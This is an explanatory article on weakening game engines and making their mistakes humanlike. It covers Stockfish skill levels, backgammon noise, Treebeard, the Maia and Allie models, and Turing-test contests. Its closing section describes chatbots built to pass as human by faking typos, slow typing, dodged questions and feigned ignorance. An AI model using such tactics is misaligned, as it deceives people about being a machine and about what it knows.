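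To derive the formula, the developers had Stockfish play at various levels against several versions of another engine, Stash, and fitted a curve to the results. Stash's ratings came from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), whose testers rate engines by playing them against one another. The games allowed each player two minutes plus one second per move, according to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*.

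The calibration of the first version of UCI_Elo, from 2019, is more fully documented. Whole skill levels were too coarse for it. *Smoothly change playing strength with skill level* (VandeVondele, 2019) reports tests in which moving from level 10 to level 11 added about 143 Elo points. VandeVondele added fractional levels by having the engine round up or down at random, so level 10.5 played as level 10 half of the time and as level 11 the other half. In the tests, it was about 68 points stronger than level 10.

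The present code uses the fraction directly when calculating weakness, but the search depth must still be a whole number. Moving from level 10 to 11 lowers weakness only from 100 to 98, so most of the 143 points presumably came from the extra half-move of search. If so, the engine's strength still jumps slightly at the ratings where the level passes a whole number.

VandeVondele (2019) tested the conversion in *UCI_Elo implementation* with a tournament between Stockfish at seventeen settings and two other engines, at one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. One of the other engines, goldfish, was fixed at 2,000, roughly its CCRL rating, and the other ratings were calculated from the results.

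| Requested rating | Measured rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 1,407 | ±52 |
| 1,740 | 1,738 | ±43 |
| 2,014 | 2,031 | ±30 |
| 2,471 | 2,515 | ±38 |
| 2,837 | 2,792 | ±51 |

VandeVondele concluded that all the settings matched within the margin of error. Two of the seventeen (2,471 and 2,562) fell slightly outside it, which is not alarming in a set of that size. The settings were in the right order and at the right distances from one another. A bigger problem, which VandeVondele pointed out, was that a point in the tournament did not equal a point on the CCRL list, even among engines. The second engine, sungorus, finished about 200 points above goldfish, although the CCRL put them 300 points apart.

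### Why the rating does not carry over to people

An Elo rating predicts scores only within the group of players whose games produced it. Human players form one group and the CCRL's engines form another, and the calibration does not connect them. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, made this point in the forum discussion *Stockfish 13 crushed and other 1500 elo engines* (2021). He said that Stockfish's developers based its levels on CCRL ratings rather than tests with humans, whereas Komodo Dragon's levels are meant to match human ratings.

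Kaufman also guessed that weak players would find a Stockfish set to their own rating too strong, while strong players would notice less of a difference, because engine lists are known to exaggerate differences in strength compared with human ratings. In the same discussion, Marcel Vanthoor, the author of the engine Rustic, repeated a rule of thumb that converts a CCRL rating to a human one by multiplying it by 0.7 and adding 840, which would make a 1,500 engine worth 1,890 among humans. Vanthoor had taken the rule from someone else's post and gave no data for it. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, Kaufman asked other forum members what actually happened when people played the levels, but the replies turned into an argument about how good older engines were.

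Extra time also doesn't make the weakened engine play better. Stockfish set to 2,000 chooses its move at depth 5, whether the game lasts two minutes or four hours. An ordinary search from the starting position can reach that depth in about four milliseconds. A human opponent plays much better in four hours than in two minutes, so the same setting will seem strong in a fast game and weak in a slow one. The advantage of this method is that the engine plays at about the same strength on a slow phone and a fast desktop.

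The same effect explains a large gap at the top of the scale. In *Stockfish 10 x64 Level ELO's (WIP)*, a forum member who was rating the levels found that level 20 beat level 19 about 99 per cent of the time, which means a difference of about 800 points by the Elo formula. Searching four candidate lines takes longer than searching one, and Stockfish's *Useful data* puts the loss at 199 Elo points when the time is fixed. But level 19 chooses at a fixed depth, and when the depth is fixed at 18, searching four lines makes the engine about 60 points stronger. Most of the gap must therefore come from ignoring everything the search finds after depth 20, along with the lottery. The gap should grow if both sides get more time.

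### The eight levels on Lichess

Lichess, a free chess site, offers computer opponents from level 1 to level 8. Its program fishnet, which runs the engine, sets a skill level, a maximum depth and a maximum time for each level. The ratings in the last column are for humans in slow, over-the-board games and come from a forum post, *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, whose author admits more or less making up the first three.

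| Lichess level | Skill Level | Maximum depth | Maximum time | Rough human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 5 | 0.05 s | Under 400 |
| 2 | −5 | 5 | 0.1 s | 500 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 0.15 s | 800 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 s | 1,100 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.3 s | 1,500 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 0.4 s | 1,900 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | 0.5 s | 2,300 |
| 8 | 20 | 22 | 1 s | 2,800 or more |

At levels 5 to 7, the maximum depth ends the search before the engine reaches the depth at which it would normally choose a move. Skill Level 7, for example, would normally choose after depth 8, but the search stops at depth 5. The engine then applies the formula to the results so far. Level 8 has no added error. Fabian Fichter, the developer of Fairy-Stockfish, confirmed in *What is "Stockfish Level 8" on Lichess? (2021)* that this level plays at full strength for one second or until depth 22, whichever comes first. Fichter had not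 checked whether Lichess adjusts the time for faster and slower computers.

Lichess level 4 allows a rough comparison with Stockfish's own scale. It uses Skill Level 3, which chooses its move after depth 4, so the depth limit should not weaken it. Skill Level 3 corresponds to a rating of about 1,730 on Stockfish's scale, but the forum post's estimate is about 1,100. The 630-point difference is in the opposite direction from Kaufman's guess. This doesn't prove Kaufman wrong, because the estimate is rough and Lichess uses a different version of the engine, but nobody should rely on the number without playing some games against the setting.

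The negative levels exist because Lichess uses Fairy-Stockfish, a version that also plays chess variants and accepts skill levels down to −20. At these levels, the engine can miss a mate in one. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Blass described a game in which level 2 had a mate in one, played a different rook move, and later lost to a beginner. Blass assumed the move was random and asked how likely such moves were. Blass correctly ruled out the short search as the cause, since even a depth-1 search finds a mate in one.

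If Fairy-Stockfish uses the same formula as Stockfish, the move was not a matter of luck. Level 2 plays at Skill Level −5, where weakness is 130, so the first term raises a bad move's score by 130/128 of the amount by which it trails the best move. For ordinary moves the extra 2/128 is small, and the engine picks almost at random among its four candidates. But Stockfish scores a forced mate at nearly 32,000 points. A move 31,000 points worse than mate has about 31,480 added to its score, which puts it 480 points ahead, and the random term is worth only about a pawn. Level 2 would therefore miss every mate in one unless all of its candidates gave mate. Level 3, with a weakness of 122, would never miss one.

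According to a reply to Blass, level 2 starts from an opening book taken from players rated 1,000 to 1,200. Its first few moves therefore imitate those players, and the added errors begin when the book runs out.

### Noise in the evaluation

Stockfish alters only its final choice of move, but a program can also alter the evaluation itself, as GNU Backgammon, a free backgammon program, does. GNU Backgammon evaluates a position by estimating the probability of each outcome, including wins and losses that count double or triple. Its *Noise* page explains that the program can add a random amount to each of these probabilities. The amounts follow a normal distribution, so small changes are more common than large ones.

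The user sets the size of the noise with a single number. The manual describes this number as a limit, but it is more likely to be the standard deviation, unless the program cuts off extreme values. The program generates the noise with a Box–Muller transform, which turns evenly distributed random numbers into normally distributed ones, and these have no upper limit.

On that reading, suppose one move wins 55 per cent of the time and another wins 50 per cent, ignoring double and triple games. The program chooses the worse move about 28 per cent of the time with noise of 0.060, and about 1 per cent of the time with noise of 0.015. If the noise value is a limit instead, both figures would be lower.

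GNU Backgammon's *Predefined settings* lists eight levels. The lowest four (beginner, casual play, intermediate and advanced) add noise of 0.060, 0.050, 0.030 and 0.015. The fifth, expert, adds no noise. At all five levels, the program looks no further than the immediate move. The three levels above expert are stronger because they look further ahead or consider more moves. The program thus weakens its play to expert level by limiting its search, and below that by adding noise.

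Noise probably weakens play more when the noisy levels don't look ahead, because a deep search can play surprisingly well even with a bad evaluation. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, complained that it still played at about 1,800 with a purely random evaluation, when the goal was 800 or less. He attributed this to mobility, the number of moves a side has available. If the final positions get random scores between 0 and 1, the highest of two scores averages 0.67 and the highest of twenty averages 0.95. A search for high scores therefore favours positions where it has many moves and the opponent has few, which is a sensible way to play chess. Daniel Shawul, another programmer in the discussion, tried the idea and got play well below 1,000, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the program.

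### Checking the backgammon levels

Michel (2014), in *Error rate of predefined settings*, measured how well GNU Backgammon plays at its preset levels, which have names like "beginner" and "advanced". Michel had each level play about 500 games, then analysed the moves with the same program, looking two half-moves ahead. The error rate is the average amount a player loses per move through mistakes, in thousandths of a point. Michel was answering a question about error rates as Snowie, a commercial backgammon program, calculates them.

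The GNU Backgammon manual rates players in bands from "Supernatural" to "Awful!", but its scale differs from Snowie's. Snowie divides the total error by all the moves of both players, while GNU Backgammon divides it only by the decisions that involved a real choice. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* cites a comparison of about 300 matches in which GNU Backgammon's error rates were on average 1.4 times as high as Snowie's. Michel's figures need to be adjusted for this difference before they are compared with the bands.

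| Level | Noise | Michel's error rate | Multiplied by 1.4 | Manual's band for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.060 | 38 | 53 | Awful! (above 35) |
| Casual play | 0.050 | 31 | 43 | Awful! (above 35) |
| Intermediate | 0.030 | 24 | 34 | Beginner (26–35) |
| Advanced | 0.015 | 7 | 10 | Advanced (8–12) |
| Expert | None | 1.7 | 2.4 | World Class (2–5) |

Only the advanced level plays as well as its label suggests. The three levels below it play worse than their labels suggest, and expert plays better. Without the conversion, the intermediate level would have fallen in the "Casual Player" band and looked only slightly too weak. However, the factor of 1.4 is an average and may not hold exactly for very bad play. Michel also thought that expert's true rate was probably closer to 3, because the analysis is imperfect, but that rate is still in the World Class band after conversion.

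The steps between levels are also uneven. Halving the noise from 0.060 to 0.030 reduces the error rate by a little over a third, but halving it again to 0.015 reduces it by about 70 per cent. Small amounts of noise only change the order of moves that are nearly equal, so as the noise shrinks, mistakes become rarer and less serious. Michel found the spread of error rates somewhat inadequate. No preset suits a player between intermediate and advanced, but such a player can enter a noise value between 0.015 and 0.030 by hand.

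### Fresh noise and repeatable noise

Normally, GNU Backgammon draws new noise for every evaluation, so it may play the same roll in the same position well today and badly tomorrow. A "deterministic noise" option makes the errors repeatable. The program hashes the position into a string of bytes that looks random but is always the same for that position, then derives the noise from the sum of the bytes. These sums are also roughly normally distributed, so the errors are about the same size as before. But if the program overrates a position once, it will overrate it every time. With this option, a "beginner" would play each of the 15 possible opening rolls the same way in every game.

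Repeatable noise matters most when a program searches. A chess engine returns to the same positions at each new depth and through different move orders, so if the noise changed on every visit, the engine would keep contradicting its earlier results. *Reducing Strength*, a discussion among chess programmers, therefore recommends deriving any random weakening from the position's hash, which keeps the weakening for each position the same throughout the search. Stockfish can use fresh random numbers because it draws them only when choosing among candidate moves it has already evaluated, so they don't affect the search.

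The choice also affects how easily someone can remove the noise. For fresh noise, it is enough to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. In the example of two moves 250 points apart, Stockfish at level 0 plays the worse move 35 per cent of the time, but the worse move gets a majority of 25 choices only about 6 per cent of the time. This method still won't recover a move that the engine could only have found by searching deeper. It also doesn't remove repeatable noise, because every answer contains the same error.

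An engine that varies its moves in the same position has not necessarily been weakened. At full strength, Stockfish's moves can vary because it searches on several processor threads at once, and their timing differs slightly on every run. In *Stockfish randomicity*, amchess (2023) attributed the variation to the random number in the Skill Level code, but other programmers replied that the engine uses that code only when someone has lowered its level.

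## Making a game program's mistakes look human

A weakened chess engine can play at exactly the rating its user asked for and still be a poor opponent. Players usually complain that it plays perfectly for a while and then makes an absurd move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) quotes a player rated 1,139 who found some of the moves of Lichess's weaker Stockfish levels bizarre and even catastrophic. The player wrote that a novice might miss an obvious fork (an attack on two pieces at once), but "they would never give up their queen for no reason". At its weaker levels, Stockfish chooses among moves at random in a way that takes account of how bad a mistake is, but not of how easily a person would make it.

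Giving the program less computation has the same drawback. West (2009), in *Intelligent Mistakes*, warns that such a program starts to make silly mistakes no person would make, and that the player then stops feeling that the opponent is real.

### The snooker program that played too well

West, a co-founder of the game studio Neversoft, had learned this about twenty years earlier on his first commercial game, Steve Davis World Snooker. Snooker players use a white ball to knock, or "pot", the other balls into pockets. Good players also use positional play, planning where the white will stop so that their next shot is easy. West's program didn't plan ahead. It potted the most valuable ball it could, which was simple because it had the exact position of every ball. For the easy setting, West added a random error to the angle of each shot.

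Towards the end of the project, the client complained that the program played too well. West assumed the client meant the expert setting and made it less accurate. The client then complained about the loss of accuracy, so West changed it back. Eventually the client visited the office and explained that the problem was the easy setting. The program missed plenty of shots, which was fine, but its positional play was too good. It seemed to leave the white ball in a convenient place after each shot, either to play safe or to line up the next one.

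The program worked out where the white had to strike the other ball and hit the white at a speed that depended on the distance. It didn't plan where the white would stop, so there was no positional play to weaken. According to West, people assume a computer thinks as they would in the same situation. The program could pot a ball from almost anywhere, so almost any position looked like a good one. A person would have needed careful planning to get the same results.

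The client accepted the program's misses but objected to a skill that the program did not have. This is one anecdote, told two decades later, but it shows why a correct error rate may not be enough.

West's remedy is to have the program work out the good move in full and then choose a mistake that makes sense. In a World Series of Poker game that West worked on, the computer players at every difficulty level simulated tens of thousands of hands to estimate their chance of winning, and the levels differed only after that step. If the human bet a large sum and a weak computer player had a 75 per cent chance of holding the better hand, an intelligent mistake would be to fold, because a timid person might do the same. For snooker, West suggests that the program miss on purpose and leave the white where the human has an attractive shot, which takes more calculation than potting the ball.

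Deliberate mistakes are easy to hide in poker, since opponents don't normally see the cards a player folds. Chess players can see the whole board, so the mistake has to look like one a person would make.

### How Treebeard overlooks a threat

Treebeard is the engine of Chess Free, an Android app that at its peak played more than a million games a day. Jeff Rollason, Treebeard's developer, designed it to make mistakes in what it notices. *Playing Badly Well* (Rollason, 2019) begins by explaining why the usual methods fail.

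An engine with a very short search still has to follow captures to the end, because otherwise it can't determine who comes out ahead in an exchange. With that capture search, it plays too well for beginners even if it otherwise searches only one half-move ahead. Adding random amounts to the evaluation works only if they are larger than the value of a pawn, but amounts that large also lead to pointless moves, such as retreating a knight to its starting square. With either method, the engine detects every attack equally well at any depth, whereas people overlook unexpected attacks and miss more of them when they have to imagine the board several moves ahead.

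Before each search, Treebeard gives every square an error value, the sum of two random numbers. The higher the value, the more likely the program is to miss a threat on that square. The values stay fixed until the search is over. If the program drew new ones at every position, one part of the search would find a threat that another part had missed, and most of the mistakes would disappear. Chess programmers derive noise from a position's hash for much the same reason.

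While it searches, the program also marks the squares involved in the line of moves it is examining. It is less likely to overlook threats on those squares, especially the ones close to the current move. For each attacked piece, it then goes through a series of tests:

| Circumstance | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|
| The attacked piece is valuable, above all a king or queen | Harder to overlook |
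| The attacker is far away | Easier to overlook |
| The attacker is on the same file or rank (column or row) | Harder to overlook |
| More than one piece attacks the target | Harder to overlook |
| The attacker has just moved, or moved earlier in the line | Harder to overlook, especially if it has just moved |
| A defender of the target has become pinned or tied to another piece | Easier to overlook |
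| The threat arises deeper in the search | Easier to overlook |

Rollason considers depth probably the most important of these. The program then makes a few smaller adjustments, such as one for the number of pieces on the board. If the combined error passes a threshold, the program does not work out captures on that square. It may then fail to search moves that would rescue or defend the piece, and it may misjudge who is ahead at the end of the line.

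Rollason's example is the Fajarowicz trap, which Black can set in an opening called the Budapest Gambit and which works after a careless pawn move by White. Black's knight captures a pawn next to the white king, and the king captures the knight, leaving White's queen unprotected. Black's bishop, which had been standing between the two queens, then captures another pawn and gives check. White has to deal with the check, so Black can take the queen. Black has given up a knight and a bishop for a queen and two pawns, a gain of about five pawns by the usual piece values.

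At a very low level with these errors switched off, Treebeard finds the double sacrifice immediately. With them switched on, it searches to the same depth and visits the same number of positions, but misses the sacrifice because it overlooks the attack on White's queen after the bishop's capture. Several of the tests make this oversight more likely, since the threat arises three half-moves into the line and the black queen attacks from the far end of the board without having moved. The value of the target and the open file make it less likely. A person would hardly miss the attack if it were already on the board, but might easily miss it three half-moves ahead.

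This is an added error inside the calculation, like the dropped carry in the multiplication example. Rollason found that getting the same mistake by randomising the evaluation took a random amount of three quarters of a pawn, as half a pawn was not enough. At three quarters, the rest of the play would be horrible.

In head-to-head tests at equal depth and with equal numbers of positions, the program with these errors won 15 to 40 per cent of its games, depending on the setting. If draws are ignored, this makes it about 70 to 300 Elo points weaker. Treebeard normally plays at about master strength on a phone, so even when it is 300 points weaker, it is far too strong for a beginner. The lower levels can also search less deeply and ignore some positional knowledge, and the lowest switch to increasingly random play. The model of human oversight therefore matters least at the levels beginners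 use, where absurd moves are most common.

Rollason admits having no formal, verifiable way to prove that the play is humanlike. Rollason cites as evidence the app's popularity, including a user rating at the top of about 600 chess programs in Google's store. But people rate apps for many reasons, and none of these users compared the app with the error model on and off.

### Learning mistakes from human games

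Rollason had to work out by hand what makes people overlook a threat. A program can also learn this from data, because Lichess publishes its players' games with their ratings and clock times. Maia, released in 2020, was an early large-scale attempt to do this.

Its developers first checked whether a weakened engine already plays like a weak person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) took positions from human games and measured each engine's move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which it chose the move that the person had played. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the moves.

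McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested versions of Stockfish limited only by search depth, without the random move choice that its weaker settings add. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The versions that searched deepest were also the best at predicting players of almost every rating, including weak players they would easily have beaten. Shortening the search therefore makes Stockfish worse at chess without making it play more like a weak player.

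Maia uses the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. But Maia was trained to predict the move a person would play next rather than winning moves. The network receives a position and the twelve half-moves that led to it, and gives every legal move a probability. Training adjusts the network so that the moves people actually played get higher probabilities. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine copies, one for each 100-point rating band from 1,100 to 1,900, on 12 million games each.

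Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely. It does not search ahead, because exploring only ten lines of play lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search presumably finds good moves that players at these levels would miss.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Maia on games from a month they had kept out of the training data. They discarded the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. At best, Maia predicted about 53 per cent of the players' moves. More importantly, each copy was most accurate for players near the band it had learned from. This was not true of any Stockfish version below full depth, or of the self-taught engine Leela at any particular level.

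### One model for every rating

Because the nine copies were trained separately, their predictions were inconsistent with one another. In the same position, one copy might predict the right move, the next a terrible mistake and the one after that the right move again. Real players improve more smoothly. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine copies with a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position, a method called skill conditioning. The ratings change which features of the position the network attends to, but the weights stay the same, so the network retains what it has learned about strong play even when it is set to a low rating.

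In 27 per cent of the test positions, the probability that Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose with every step in rating. For the original Maia, this happened in only 1 per cent. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22 per cent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6 per cent. Maia-2 matched an average of 53.3 per cent of the moves of three groups of players, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best single copy of Maia.

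Maia-2 uses only the current position, whereas Allie, a system that Zhang and colleagues built, processes the whole game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. They started with the weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained the system on 91 million fast games. Allie represents a player's rating as a mixture of two learned signals, one for a 500-rated player and one for a 3,000-rated player. For a rating of 1,500, the mixture is 60 per cent the weaker player's signal and 40 per cent the stronger player's.

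Allie also predicts how long a person would think about the move and who will win the game. Its predicted thinking times correlate with the real ones (r = 0.70), although they tend to be too short. Resigning is one of the moves it can choose, and it resigned in 86 per cent of the test positions where people resigned and in only 0.1 per cent of those where people played on.

The predicted thinking time also controls how much Allie searches. Allie multiplies that time by a constant to get the number of lines to explore, and Zhang and colleagues set the constant so that the average was 50 lines per move. If people thought for five seconds on average, the constant would be 10, so a move predicted to take one second would get 10 lines and one predicted to take 20 seconds would get 200. The search looks for good moves but is penalised for straying too far from the moves Allie predicts people would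 choose. This may be why search did not make Allie worse at matching human moves, as it did with Maia. Allie matched 55.7 per cent of moves without search and 55.9 per cent with it, and the improvement came from moves by players rated about 2,300 or more.

Maia-3 is more accurate still, and it does not search. Its network, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares relate to one another, which depends on how the pieces move. It receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It learned from fast Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025, resampled so that every skill level counted equally.

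Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had put together:

| Model | Parameters | Search | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest rating band | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

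These figures may slightly understate the accuracy of Maia and Maia-2. Maia-2 learned from slower games than the ones in this test. Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no access to earlier moves, but its developers did supply them and found that they added about three percentage points. If Maia ran without them here, its figure is too low. GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI had not designed for chess, matched 53.7 per cent of moves when it received the games as text, more than either Maia or Maia-2.

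The table leaves out Otter, a small model trained on 117 million games in about 30 days on one graphics processor, because its result comes from a different test. Otter matched 55.2 per cent of moves. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, compares this with the 53.3 per cent published for Maia-2, but the two figures come from different positions, and Otter's test includes the opening moves that the other tests leave out. The comparison between Otter and simpler versions of it is more reliable, because all of them were tested on the same 1.1 million positions. The version given only the board and the ratings matched 47.6 per cent. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 per cent, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2.

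### Where search helps prediction

Search may worsen predictions of club players' moves but improve predictions for the very best players, who calculate much further ahead. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. For players rated above 3,000 in fast games, this raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.

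The method improved predictions only slightly for players rated between 2,500 and 2,800. But most positions in that range lacked Stockfish's evaluations, so the result is weak evidence about whether search would help there. Carlson did have the evaluations for players rated above 2,800, and among them the benefit grew steadily with rating.

Carlson also found that engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms made up 76 to 98 per cent of the raw data above a rating of 3,000. After Carlson removed them, 105 players remained in that part of the test. The data for club players contained almost no such accounts. If a developer trained a program to imitate strong players without removing these accounts, it would learn to copy computers.

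### Why no model matches every move

Suppose 100 players with the same rating reach the same position. Sixty play a sound move, A, 25 play B, which is slightly worse, and 15 play C, which loses a knight. A program that always plays A matches 60 per cent of the players. No program can match more unless it has information that distinguishes one player from another.

Earlier moves and clock times provide some of that information. A player with 40 seconds left is perhaps more likely to play C than one with eight minutes. But Tang and colleagues point out that even the same person does not always make the same choice in the same position. The maximum accuracy is therefore well below 100 per cent, though nobody knows the exact figure. Most of the remaining errors are choices between plausible moves. The human's move was among Otter's five most likely moves in 91 per cent of positions.

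The example also shows why these models blunder too rarely. A program that always plays A never loses the knight, although 15 players in 100 do. The effect is stronger when people go wrong in different ways. If 40 players in 100 find the one good move and the other 60 split evenly between six blunders, most players have blundered, but the most common move is still the good one.

Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and calls this a known limitation of all earlier models of human chess. One reason given is that a model which predicts the most common move will always leave out the rare ones, which is true by definition. The other, that blunders are too rare to carry much weight in training, is less convincing, because this kind of training rewards a model for giving each move its true probability. An ideal model would therefore give C its full 15 per cent.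 The blunder disappears when the program picks the top move, although a real model may also underestimate rare moves.

It is easier to predict that a person will blunder than to predict which blunder they will make. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict only whether a player would blunder, and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the network was right 71.7 per cent of the time. Models that predict moves did far worse at this task.

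### Picking a move from the probabilities

A developer who wants the program to blunder as often as people do can have it draw its move at random, using the predicted probabilities. In the example, it would then lose the knight 15 times in 100. But it would match the players less often. The chance that the program and a randomly chosen player pick the same move is

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

so move-matching accuracy falls from 60 to 44.5 per cent, although the program now makes every mistake exactly as often as the players do. Someone who selects programs by move-matching accuracy will end up with one that makes too few mistakes. Published figures for Allie have the same complication. The 55.7 per cent is the accuracy of its most probable move, but when it played people without search, it drew its moves at random.

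Against opponents rated around 1,100, that version of Allie performed like a player rated 1,134. Maia, which by design plays its most probable move, performed at 1,251. The two systems also differ in other ways, but Maia's stronger play is what one would expect if choosing the most probable move removes mistakes.

Random drawing has its own weakness, because small errors in the model's probabilities accumulate over a game. If a model wrongly gives an average of 2 per cent of the probability to moves that no person would play, its chance of playing at least one of them in a 40-move game is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 per cent. An opponent rated 2,038 complained that the version of Allie that drew its moves at random, without searching, dropped a piece in a way that "seemed to come out of nowhere".

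### The right strength without the right moves

An engine can match a player's strength without playing humanlike moves. A designer can limit Stockfish's search depth until it wins half of its games against a given player, but it will still match no more than about 41 per cent of human moves. Treebeard's win rates also measure only strength.

The reverse happens too, as Zhang and colleagues found when they put several systems on Lichess to play 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people. The researchers grouped the opponents by rating and calculated each system's performance rating against each group. The calibration error is the difference between that performance rating and the group's average rating.

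| System | Moves matched | Average calibration error | Performance against 1,100-rated players | Performance against 2,500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 146 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 127 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 55.9% | 80 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

Without search, Allie matched human moves four percentage points more often than Maia but was just as weak against the best opponents. Adaptive search made it almost 400 points stronger against them, while its move-matching accuracy hardly changed. One oversight in a 40-move game is only 2.5 per cent of a player's moves, but it can decide the game. Move-matching accuracy counts every move equally, so it changes little when the model fails to calculate in the few positions where a grandmaster would have.

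Search made Allie slightly too strong for the weakest opponents. Still, an average error of 49 points is small, since a player rated 49 points above an opponent expects to score about 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues measured this error in games against people, which nobody had done for Stockfish's rating setting. The result applies to fast games on Lichess between players rated roughly 1,000 to 2,600, and slower games might give different results.

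### Whether players take it for a person

An engine's strength and move-matching accuracy do not show what its opponents will think of it. In a survey after their games, 28.9 per cent of respondents who had played Allie strongly agreed that it was humanlike, compared with 24.8 per cent for Maia. The gap was larger for enjoyment, at 38.6 against 27.5 per cent. Allie's four-point advantage in move-matching accuracy came with a similar advantage on humanlikeness, but most respondents did not strongly agree that either engine was humanlike.

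Some players complained that Allie sometimes thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. Many also criticised its blunders late in the game, although its predictions of human moves are most accurate at that stage. The players' answers are hard to interpret because they all knew they were playing a program. One player, rated 2,004, disliked Allie's willingness to exchange pieces when it was already a piece down, but added that this probably wouldn't have seemed suspicious in a normal game.

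Tang and colleagues measured behaviour instead of opinions. They randomly assigned people who challenged their Lichess bots to either Maia or Maia-2 and recorded how many asked for another game. For Maia, 40.3 per cent did, compared with 41.2 per cent for Maia-2. Researchers would need more than 20,000 games against each bot to distinguish a gap that small clearly from chance, and people may want a rematch for reasons other than humanlike play.

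A proper test has to leave players unsure whether their opponent is a person or a bot, as the BotPrize contest did in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In 2008 and 2009, each match had one judge, one bot and one other person. From 2010, several people played against several bots, and every person was also a judge. *Botprize 2010*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the judging gun each player carried. It had two kinds of fire, one for opponents the player took for bots and one for opponents the player took for people. The two looked identical, so other players could not tell which had been fired.

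To win the main prize, a bot needed a "humanness" rating of at least 50 per cent. The best result in 2011 was 37.5 per cent, according to New Atlas. In 2012, UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, both reached 52 per cent and shared the $7,000. The human players averaged only 40 per cent, according to the university's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

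The low human score makes the result harder to interpret. If the rating is the share of verdicts that called a player human, judges mistook people for bots 60 per cent of the time. A judge who met equal numbers of people and winning bots would then have been right 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The judges evidently relied on signs of humanity that the bots displayed more often than the people did. A bot that passed the 50 per cent mark also scored higher than the average person, so the human score from the same contest is a fairer standard.

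Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* reported that researchers attributed the bots' success to their imperfect play. UT^2 also held grudges, and would keep chasing one opponent even when that was not the best thing to do. PC Gamer's *Unreal Tournament 2004 custom bots pass a deathmatch Turing test* quotes its developers as explaining that people do this. Like poor aim, holding a grudge lowers the bot's score, but it also lets the judge see an apparent motive. The contest result alone cannot show whether the poor aim or the grudges mattered more.

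Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) ran a similar test in *Turing Tests in Chess*. According to SR Research's case study of the same name, 24 players each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents. One opponent was a person rated about 1,100, and another was a weakened version of Stockfish. The games began from balanced positions reached after ten moves of real games, with no forcing tactics available, so the participants could not judge an opponent by its openings.

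The participants called the weakened Stockfish's moves "strange" relatively often, which matches the complaints from Lichess players, though the sample was small (24 people). Eisma and colleagues concluded that when computers play better than any human, a Turing test in chess mainly measures whether a program can find inferior moves that resemble human ones.

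## Making a program pass as human in conversation

An opponent can identify a chess program only from its moves and timing, but a conversation program also has to write like a person. Its designer can make it misspell words, hesitate, type slowly, correct itself and leave out capital letters. It can also dodge questions or claim not to know the answers. The program can add typing errors to a finished reply, but pretending not to know something changes the reply's content.

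### Typing like a person

How much of human typing a program has to fake depends on what the judges see. In the Loebner Prize contest, judges could at one time watch each message as it was typed. Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, objected that Turing had meant judges to go by the words alone. But he was entering two programs in the 1996 contest, and thought they had no chance of winning unless they simulated typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. When judges can see each keystroke, a program can also type a wrong letter and then delete it. If the interface sends only whole messages, judges see only the errors left in the text and the length of the wait.

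Judges can immediately recognize a program that answers at full speed, and *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the contest had complex rules controlling typing speed for this reason. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes Julia, an early chatbot that delayed its messages and left some errors in them. It also mentions a 1995 entrant, Philip Maymin, whose program typed so slowly that one judge had time for only one or two questions. Slow typing also gives a judge fewer chances to find a question the program can't handle.

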